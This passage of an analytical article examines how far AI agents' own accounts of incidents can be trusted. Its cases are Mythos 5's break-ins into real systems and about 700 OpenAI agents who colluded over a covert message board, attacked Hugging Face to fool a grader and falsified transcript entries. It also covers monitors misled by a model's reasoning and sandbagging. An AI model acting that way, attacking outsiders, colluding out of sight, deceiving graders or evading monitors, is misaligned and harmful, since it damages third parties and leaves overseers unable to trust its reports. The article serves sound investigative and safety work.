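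The July report treated this model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, because it was the newest of the three. The reruns make that much less convincing. Starting again from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It might have stopped eventually. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be:

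1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43 per cent

But the probability would be much lower if whatever kept it going at first would also have kept it going later. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model's stated reason for stopping is better supported. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it stopped every time when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Recognising a real company therefore contributed to the decision to stop, though it was rarely enough by itself.

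Anthropic found another influence by changing the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. In every rerun with this change, the model gave up within four turns of its target shutting down. It had no such option in the real run. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times before its session ended. Both break-ins therefore happened partly because the models had no working way out of an impossible task. Asking them what they believed about the internet would not have revealed this.

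### Opus 4.7 said its target was real

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users. When asked follow-up questions, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to access the system. It reasoned that the exercise must cover the company because the company and the exercise shared a name and it could reach the website from the exercise's network.

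Anthropic tested this account by changing the evidence about whether the company was real separately from the evidence about permission:

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing that the business was several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
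| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission made a large difference to what it did, while more evidence that the company was real made little, as one would expect, since the model had already stated that it was real. The belief Opus 4.7 gave as its reason therefore seems to have affected its actions, so the kind of test that counted against Mythos 5's account supports Opus 4.7's.

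Opus 4.7 had almost no basis for believing that the company was part of the exercise. In replays of key moments, it questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5 per cent of the time. When Anthropic asked it to weigh the possibilities, it gave an average probability of 25 per cent that the company had no connection with the exercise. That risk of attacking a stranger is too high to justify carrying on. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not.

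The early version of Opus 4.6 never wrote that it was in a simulation. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, and it never raised the question of whether it had permission. Anthropic has assessed this older model less thoroughly than the others.

### Why Anthropic still trusts written reasoning

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling or activation readings, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. This is surprising, since the same report retracts a conclusion drawn from written reasoning. Resampling and activation readings don't rely on the model's honesty, but their results depend heavily on how researchers set them up and leave more room for interpretation.

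Investigators can use a model's reasoning as evidence without believing its conclusions. Some of the best evidence against Mythos 5's account came from its own reasoning, where it remarked that its surroundings seemed like the real internet, wrote that an upload there would be wrong, and talked itself out of the worry one action later. Anthropic had this passage in July but mistakenly accepted the conclusion without asking whether the argument for it was sound.

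An automated monitor made a similar mistake when Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor, which uses another Claude model to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

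Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The monitor flagged the internal research model's run, but probably would have missed it if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. Because a model's reasoning can mislead, it may be better to examine the actions first and read the explanation afterwards.

Most of the percentages also come from Claude-based graders, which sorted thousands of answers into categories. Anthropic's staff read the flagged outputs but could not check everything. A grader that was too strict or too lenient would distort a single rate, such as the 13 per cent of answers acknowledging harm. It would distort a comparison between two conditions less, provided it made similar errors in both. This is one reason to give the results at action 67 more weight than any single percentage.

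### Lying, bias or indifference

When Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, it could have been lying, reaching a biased conclusion, or making a remark that had little to do with its actions.

The statement was a lie only if Mythos 5 believed the internet was real and wrote the opposite to mislead. Its greater candour in private, its contradictory answers and the 44 odd activation readings all fit this, but each has another plausible explanation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Mythos 5 also wrote its doubts openly in the transcript and never tried to hide what it had done. None of this rules out lying, but an investigator would need better evidence to allege it.

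The evidence for bias is much stronger, because Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet when it saw them separately but mostly failed to when they were an obstacle to its task. The bias may have come partly from training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of its reinforcement learning training episodes, Mythos 5 correctly judged that its surroundings were simulated and used this to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour.

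Anthropic found no single cause. But it trained Mythos 5 without some exercises designed to teach models to respect boundaries, and it now considers this a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the finished Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

Bias can explain why Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was a simulation, but not why it was just as likely to go ahead when it wrote that the target might be real. That looks more like indifference to the risk, which Anthropic calls recklessness. The indifference was not complete, since an outright statement that a host was real stopped the original plan.

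The experiments are good at showing whether a belief affected the models' actions, but much worse at telling a lie from a bias, because a liar and a sincere but biased reasoner could write the same sentences and take the same steps. Bias and indifference can also occur together, and Anthropic concluded that they did in Mythos 5.

### Checks from outside Anthropic

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests that Anthropic didn't run. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose,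 so a misconfiguration like the one in Anthropic's tests can't explain these actions.

AISI was more careful in its claims about the model's beliefs than Anthropic had been a few days earlier. AISI's researchers said on 4 August that they were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

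In their later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is stronger evidence of indifference than Anthropic's finding at action 67, where the model wrote only that the target might be real. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

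A drawback of Anthropic's own simulated replica of the incidents is that a model claiming to be in a simulation is right. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, so the replica couldn't show what the model would do if it were sure the situation was real.

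The British researchers partly avoided the problem by examining the reasons that models gave. If a model is right about being in a simulation but has no good grounds for thinking so, it might reach the same conclusion on the real internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* describes 100 varied scenarios that measure whether a model will attack people unconnected with its task. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

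METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks and gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's staff, who could share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but this relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review.

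## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: reasoning, logs and altered transcripts

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had much more direct access to the evidence than METR had in its October review of Anthropic. They read the agents' raw reasoning and their messages to one another, and formed a different view of the main motive than either company had. But some of the agents had altered their own transcripts, and the investigators needed other AI agents to read the transcripts.

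### Two companies reconstruct the attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intrusion, and the company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The company did not know which model was responsible and offered no motive.

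The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own research systems. A day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the company's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already revoked two of those credentials while responding to the breach.

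OpenAI (2026) said publicly on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag as proof. It said that the models broke in to get "secret information" for cheating on the test, and that they obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database.

Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on 29 July, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary. The company recovered records of about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July. While forcing the agent out, staff retrieved logs from an outside machine it was using as a base, and they compared these with Hugging Face's own server logs. They inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. The only customer content it opened was five datasets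 that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test.

The choice of datasets is good evidence that the attack was related to the test, since an ordinary thief would probably have taken more. But it barely helps distinguish between two possible motives, because an agent looking for answers and an agent trying to find out how the grading worked might well open the same five datasets.

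Outsiders were also guessing at the agents' attitude. On 29 July Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who had worked on Hugging Face's reconstruction, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AI executives had been demanding more detail from OpenAI for several days. The questions Fortune (2026) quoted on 24 July included "How did it rationalize its behavior?", which no one could answer from Hugging Face's server logs.

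### What the outside investigators had

OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had turned a shared software store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. The investigators estimated that the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

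At first the investigators had far fewer transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face, although OpenAI later found the writers of six.

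OpenAI then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and another six to a likely agent. They could not trace the remaining one, so the share of messages from agents outside the set is probably below 5 per cent. They could run this check because the board and the transcripts were separate records. They could not have known from the transcripts alone how many were missing.

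### Why the agents attacked

Many ExploitGym tasks, roughly 30 to 40 per cent by its creators' estimate, turned out to be impossible because the flaw that the agent had to use could not give it the flag. Agents given such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of starting the main message board on the evening of 8 July, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and one agent had confirmed the method against a real flag.

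The agents therefore had the answers well before 11 July, when hundreds of them turned to attacking Hugging Face. They held the answers back because they thought a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show them how the grader worked, so that they could fool it.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

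| Motive expressed in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

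The first two groups must overlap by at least:

97 + 89 − 100 = 86

At least 86 of the 100 agents expressed both motives, so the explanation the companies gave in July had some basis but was incomplete. When the analyst had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. They thought the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's records for what they revealed about the grader.

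The order of events is better evidence than the percentages. An agent has little reason to steal a flag it can already produce, and an impossible task has no legitimate solution to steal. In its own August report, OpenAI adds that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The order is also well established, because roughly two days separated the discovery about the flags from the mass attack, and the investigators' estimates of when individual actions took place were wrong by at most about nine hours in a test.

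Some agents may have started out looking for solutions and become interested in the grader later. OpenAI dates the first requests on the board for material from Hugging Face to 8 July, probably before any agent had confirmed that the flags worked. OpenAI's report, which came out on the same day as the investigators' and drew partly on their work, still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

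Only the agents' own words could have revealed their interest in the grader. Their messages are especially useful because they wrote them for one another to act on, so an agent that misdescribed what it was looking for would have received the wrong help.

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were doing something unintended, contrary to the suggestion that they might not have seen anything wrong. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Mythos 5, by contrast, mostly wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real.

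The agents could still be wrong about their own part in events. The agent that founded the main board later wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. The investigators compared its transcript with other agents' and found that it had posted the first message there and the others had copied it. It had not seen them copy it, and its guess at an explanation left out its own influence.

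Wijk and colleagues also could not test whether the stated motives had caused the attack. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and locked away after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or resample its transcripts, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. A useful test would have been to tell the agents that no grader would read their transcripts and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

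### Transcripts written for an imagined reader

OpenAI was not checking how the agents obtained their flags, so they could have received full marks just by submitting them. But the agents wrongly feared that a grader would check, which gave them a reason to make their transcripts look innocent. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates that used a looser definition were about 50 per cent.

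Some agents went further and falsified transcript entries. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such entries, but all the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

That percentage is a minimum, because Wijk and colleagues counted 96 altered transcripts but knew that their AI search had missed several others. The search may also have found only obvious alterations because it would have missed subtle ones. They reply that a crude test is far from a concealed falsification, and that they would have expected to find some attempts in between. This is a fair argument, though it assumes that the search would have caught those attempts.

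The investigators learned about the alterations only on their third visit, because an earlier search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, they would have published a report that trusted the transcripts too much.

OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this finding. It states that no attempt OpenAI observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report explains the difference.

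The alterations cast less doubt on the finding about motive than on the record of what the agents did. The agents falsified entries about actions and results, not their reasoning. For some reason they seemed to think the grader would ignore their reasoning, and they openly discussed in it how to deceive the grader. An agent writing its reasoning to impress a grader is unlikely to have included such discussions. The investigators also searched for agents trying to manipulate their own reasoning and found none, but this is weaker evidence because a successful attempt would look like ordinary reasoning.

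Hugging Face's logs can be used to check the transcripts' record of the agents' actions. An agent that falsified that record would also have had to make it match logs kept by another company. A similar problem exposed Olympic Destroyer's forger. Wijk and colleagues did not repeat this check for the whole attack. They relied on the two companies' timelines for some of the technical details and concentrated on the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

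The message board may be less secure. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that anything important changed, partly because the agents had little reason to alter the board. However, the investigators had no transcripts from the days just before the copy.

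The names on messages could also be wrong. One agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. On 13 July agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could confirm who had sent them, and 19 agents had posted keys by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could usually identify the real sender by tracing a message to the transcript of the agent that had posted it.

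### AI analysts as witnesses

Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Suppose that each had only a million, or about 750,000 words, and that a person read 250 words a minute:

750,000 ÷ 250 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours

1,300 × 50 = 65,000 hours

That is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These AI analysts searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of findings. The investigators then read some passages themselves, mostly ones the analysts had picked out.

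When an analyst wrote that an agent had attacked Hugging Face to learn about the grader, it was giving its own account of the agent's account. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and powered about 5 per cent of the agents.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some of this went badly. One analyst missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Many claims from a more open-ended search did not hold up. The researchers expect that the analysts made other mistakes nobody has caught, and they believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

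The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst failed to say clearly that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents, which had no authority over Hugging Face's code.

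An analyst might also have lied. During the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents on activity it knew was unwanted. Reading about that cooperation might have encouraged the analysts to protect the agents in the transcripts. The investigators saw no specific case of lying, but they couldn't rule it out and weren't confident they would have noticed it.

If the analysts were too charitable, the findings that favor the agents are the most doubtful. Charitable analysts would be unlikely to invent the conclusion that the agents wanted to fool the grader and knew the attack was out of bounds, because it is unflattering to the agents. The investigators could also quote the agents' own words to support it.

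The more reassuring findings are less certain. The analysts reported that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. An analyst that overlooked or excused deception would have reported the same thing. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers, which supports the analysts' finding somewhat. But it reviewed the reasoning from millions of runs, so it presumably relied on AI models as well.

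Hugging Face had also used AI analysts, and by accident it ended up with one that had no connection to the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model from another developer, on its own machines. GLM-5.2 can make mistakes like any other model. But if a similar model had read even a sample of OpenAI's transcripts, the investigators could have compared its summaries with GPT-5.6 Sol's and read for themselves the passages where the two disagreed.

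### OpenAI's limits on the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The investigators could not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, how OpenAI had responded, or how the behaviour had arisen during training.

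Excluding training left out part of the explanation for the attack. OpenAI's report traces the agents' improvised messaging back to training runs in May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that produced the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. An agent explaining itself in July would probably not have known this. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what happened in training, and OpenAI has an interest in how people understand it.

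OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the rest are paraphrased. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits. They also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by a worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, though they stand by their findings.

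Forlini's (2026) press article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI's own report as less technical than Hugging Face's reconstruction, with no code and none of the real messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month. Wijk and colleagues' report partly makes up for this by reproducing many of the messages.

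Forlini also pointed out that OpenAI had not published the agents' prompt, and the company did not respond to her question about it. Wijk and colleagues only summarise the instructions, which told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. They trace the agents' belief that a grader would read their transcripts to the paper that introduced ExploitGym. But the agents could reasonably have expected from the prompt's warning that somebody would check how they got their flags, so the prompt may have contributed to the belief that led to the attack.

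## What the cases share, where they differ, and what evidence overrides a self-report

How much of each account survived checking varied widely across the seven cases:

| Case and speaker | Claim about method | Reason to doubt it | Evidence that decided | What remained of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guccifer 2.0: a persona posing as a lone Romanian | It entered the DNC through a flaw in NGP VAN | The story hid a state's role | Malware, server records and stolen logins | The persona did hold stolen documents |
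| Snowflake: a person claiming to be the thief | One employee's login led to hundreds of customers' data | A breach of the provider could bring a larger ransom | Earlier leaks of passwords for most of the accounts used | Someone did enter demo accounts with a former employee's login |
| Attacks attributed to AI: Anthropic, on how spies used Claude | Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work | Anthropic was also promoting Claude's abilities | None in public | Claude's involvement is plausible, but its share is unconfirmed |
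| Hint experiments: reasoning models | The model worked its answer out from the question | Researchers had planted a hint | The answer changed when they added the hint | Models usually write out the working for hints that are hard to use |
| Arithmetic and tool use: Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3 | Haiku carried the one; o3 ran a program | Both gave the explanation a person would give | Haiku's activations; o3's lack of any tool | Haiku did use the last digits; o3 ran nothing |
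| Claude's break-ins: Mythos 5 | It attacked because it thought the internet was simulated | It had noticed signs that the internet was real | Reruns in which it voiced more doubt but attacked about as often | An outright statement that a host was real stopped its original plan |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: about 700 agents | They mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked | Some agents had falsified transcript entries | They could produce the answers two days before the mass attack | The motive stands, though nobody could rerun the main model |

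Several of the false accounts included true details. When investigators confirm one, such as Guccifer 2.0's possession of stolen documents, they confirm only that detail and whatever follows from it.

### Lying and not knowing

Attackers usually know how they got in, so an investigator should ask what they gain from the version they tell. But whoever wrote Guccifer 2.0's posts may have known little about the break-in, and a seller of stolen data may have heard about the method from a partner. Models lack accurate information about what they did much more often than attackers do, so showing that a model had no reason to lie supports its account much less than it would support a hacker's.

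A frank admission doesn't show that a model understands its own mistake. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to match pieces of writing to authors of different ages, then learned the right answers and explained their reasoning. In 603 sessions they blamed the text or the set-up only four times. Yet the model that described its bias most fluently was also the most biased. The paper measured self-criticism partly by the crude method of counting words, but the result is what you would expect if the models were writing plausible apologies.

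Models' descriptions of their own habits are not much better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared these descriptions with behaviour and reports an average correlation of only 0.04 when researchers asked models directly about themselves, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models also understated how often they did harmful things. Asking about AI assistants in general raised the correlation to 0.16 and removed most of the understatement. A model's description of itself may therefore be mostly a description of AI assistants in general, with the unflattering parts toned down.

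### Running it again

Investigators cannot rerun the GRU's April 2016 intrusion without the stolen DCCC password to see whether it would have got into the DNC some other way. The nearest substitute is to compare many victims of the same attackers, as Mandiant did in the Snowflake case, but victims differ in many ways at once. With an AI model, researchers can restart from the same point in a transcript with one fact changed, and repeat this hundreds of times to see whether the original behaviour was a fluke.

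That advantage depends on access to the model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This could reveal causes that editing a transcript would not, such as a reward given months earlier for cheating. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

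### Boasts, admissions and silence

An extortionist loses nothing by boasting of skill and may get a larger ransom, so the boast is weak evidence. A guilty plea is better evidence because it can send the speaker to prison for years.

An admission does a model no such harm, but its unprompted report that it used a hint is still strong evidence, because models seldom report using one when they haven't. The report is much weaker evidence if someone has told the model to look for hints, since Mehta's models then appeared to report hints that weren't there.

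Silence is much weaker evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 per cent of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Someone reading only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases, so a hint's absence from the answer is even weaker evidence that the model didn't follow it than its absence from the reasoning.

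Admissions are also easier to check than denials. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model admitting a fault can show where it is, whereas checking a denial means searching for every fault the model might have left out. But they warn that a model might answer honestly only the questions people think to ask. In their tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to avoid a score that would block its release.

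### Refuting a report and removing the reason to believe it

Some evidence shows that a report is false, while other evidence shows only that the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. In the second case, the report's likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the claim may still be true.

The tests gave o3 no tools, so its claim to have run a program was false. Proof that GRU officers wrote Guccifer 2.0's posts removed the reason to believe the NGP VAN story but did not show that it was false.

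Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of Claude's break-ins. The claim that Claude knew its targets were real is separate, and the evidence for it is much weaker, though some readers might have inferred it from the withdrawal.

### Which evidence should win

The ranking below puts first the evidence that can most often overturn a self-report by itself:

| Rank | Evidence | What it can do | When it fails |
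|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records the actor could not write to | Refute or confirm a claim about actions | The actor gained write access, or the step left no record |
| 2 | Proof that the claimed method was impossible | Refute the claim as stated | A slightly different method would have worked |
| 3 | Reruns with the alleged cause removed | Test a claim about causes | The edit changes something else, or earlier steps keep the behaviour going |
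| 4 | Contradictions between statements | Remove the reason to believe at least one of them | The speaker changed its mind, or the questions differed |
| 5 | Details only the actor could know | Support a report, or override somebody else's denial | The details leaked, or concern another part of the story |
| 6 | Internal readings | Suggest what to test next | Nobody knows how often the tool is wrong |

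The ranking of evidence depends on the claim. Server logs rarely show what an agent believed, so reruns are usually the best evidence about a belief. Private details rank low because they mostly support a report rather than overturn it, though a file that an intruder left on Oracle's login server did overturn the company's denial.

Investigators also have to find out which copy of a record they are reading. In the Hugging Face case, agents altered some logs of their own actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the transcripts they had received did not come from those logs. An investigator who relied on the altered logs, believing that the agents could not change them, could have reached the wrong conclusion.

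The strength of proof that a claimed action was impossible depends on how well the investigator understands the claim. Such proof was conclusive against o3 but weaker against Guccifer 2.0, who might have meant a different flaw.

Reruns need a control, since adding any text can change what a model does. In Anthropic's reruns of its internal research model, adding a neutral sentence at the start of the model's reasoning raised its back-off rate from 5.5 to 14 per cent. A sentence about the company being real should therefore be compared with the neutral sentence, because some of its apparent effect may come from the interruption.

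Anthropic asked the same model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no 225 times, but in 210 of those answers it went on with the task anyway. It usually either argued that the target was simulated or narrowed what it was doing. Continuing was consistent with saying no if the model believed the target was simulated, but the answers can't show whether it sincerely believed this. They do show that its stated principle did little to restrain it.

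Internal readings come last because researchers have trouble establishing what a model believes. To test a lie detector, they need examples of false statements that they already know the model believes to be false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) dealt with this by training 13 models to hide a belief and checking that it appeared in the models' reasoning. One set of models used the belief that the user was a woman when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's sex.

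They measured each detector by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies it catches and the share of honest statements it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that used activations or the model's output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when researchers simply instructed models to lie. On the specially trained models, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. If the best of the three makes both kinds of error equally often, the likelihood ratio of its alarm is:

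0.65 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.9

A detector that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

The evidence on how Haiku adds numbers should rank above other internal readings, because the researchers changed the model's activations as well as reading them, and changing them is closer to a rerun.

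### What American courts require of a confession

In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court set out how much support an accused person's out-of-court statement needs before a jury can convict on it.

Opper supplied goggles for Air Force survival kits. The Air Force rejected them in January 1951, then accepted them after an employee named Hollifield argued for them. Opper later told the FBI that he had given Hollifield $1,000 that April, but called it a loan. Prosecutors had a record of a phone call from Hollifield's home to Opper on 13 April, a $1,000 cheque dated the same day, and an airline ticket in Hollifield's name to Chicago, where Opper lived, for 14 April.

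The Court required "substantial independent evidence which would tend to establish the trustworthiness of the statement". This evidence didn't have to prove the crime by itself. The phone, bank and airline records were enough to support Opper's admission that he had paid Hollifield, but they were as consistent with a loan as with a bribe. Prosecutors had to use other evidence to prove that Hollifield had helped with the goggles. The Court also held that explanations and excuses need support just as admissions do.

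The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. United States* (1954), a tax case, gives the reasons for the rule. Police may force or induce a confession, and the accused may be unable to prove it. Even without force, the strain of an investigation can confuse people, and some confess falsely and voluntarily. Judges know this from experience that most jurors don't have.

*Smith* also shows how evidence can seem independent when it isn't. A government agent testified about Smith's modest earnings before the years in dispute, but the agent had learned about them from Smith. The Court therefore looked for further support and found it in tax records. The same weakness arises when a second AI model reads an agent's summary of its own work and agrees with it.

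The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, quoted in *Forte v. United States* (1937), thought the rule so open to abuse that it was "a positive obstruction to the course of justice". The Supreme Court conceded in *Smith* that the rule takes some decisions away from juries and should go no further than the danger it guards against requires. In *U.S. v. Irving* (2005), the Second Circuit described it as a "gatekeeping function". The rule keeps juries from convicting on unreliable statements, but a statement that satisfies it may still be false.

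Much of this also applies to models, especially the treatment of excuses. "I deleted it by mistake" contains an admission and an excuse. A log that confirms the deletion doesn't show that it was a mistake, just as Opper's cheque didn't prove that he had made a loan.

The Court also recalled in *Opper* that it had treated statements made before a crime as free of the weaknesses of later confessions. A model's reasoning before it acts has a similar advantage over its answer to an accusation, though a smaller one if the model expects somebody to grade the reasoning.

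The reasons for distrust differ, however. A model does not fear prison, but a leading question can push it towards agreement, and training can reward it for admitting faults. The consequences of a mistake differ too. A court that believes a false confession may imprison an innocent person, while a company may do no more than suspend an agent's permission to delete files for a day, which is reasonable without corroboration. The company should have much better evidence before it retrains the model to fix the cause named in the confession.

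### An invented case: "I deleted the folder by mistake"

Suppose a law firm asks an AI agent to free 200 gigabytes on a server. The agent deletes a folder containing the only copies of 3,000 scanned contracts. When a manager asks what happened, the agent writes, "I deleted the folder by mistake. I thought it was a temporary copy."

An agent that says it deleted a folder because it thought the folder was a temporary copy is making three claims: what it did, what it believed, and that the belief was its reason for acting.

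The investigator first saves the transcript and the server logs, asks the developer to keep the exact version of the model, and suspends the agent's permission to delete files. The investigator then puts any further questions to copies of the agent restarted from the saved transcript, because each question adds text that could influence the next answer.

The firm can also fix weaknesses in its systems before it learns the motive. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, the company's founder, Jer Crane, emphasized the surrounding systems more than the agent's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single API call erase the data without confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume. A dramatic confession can draw attention away from faults like these.

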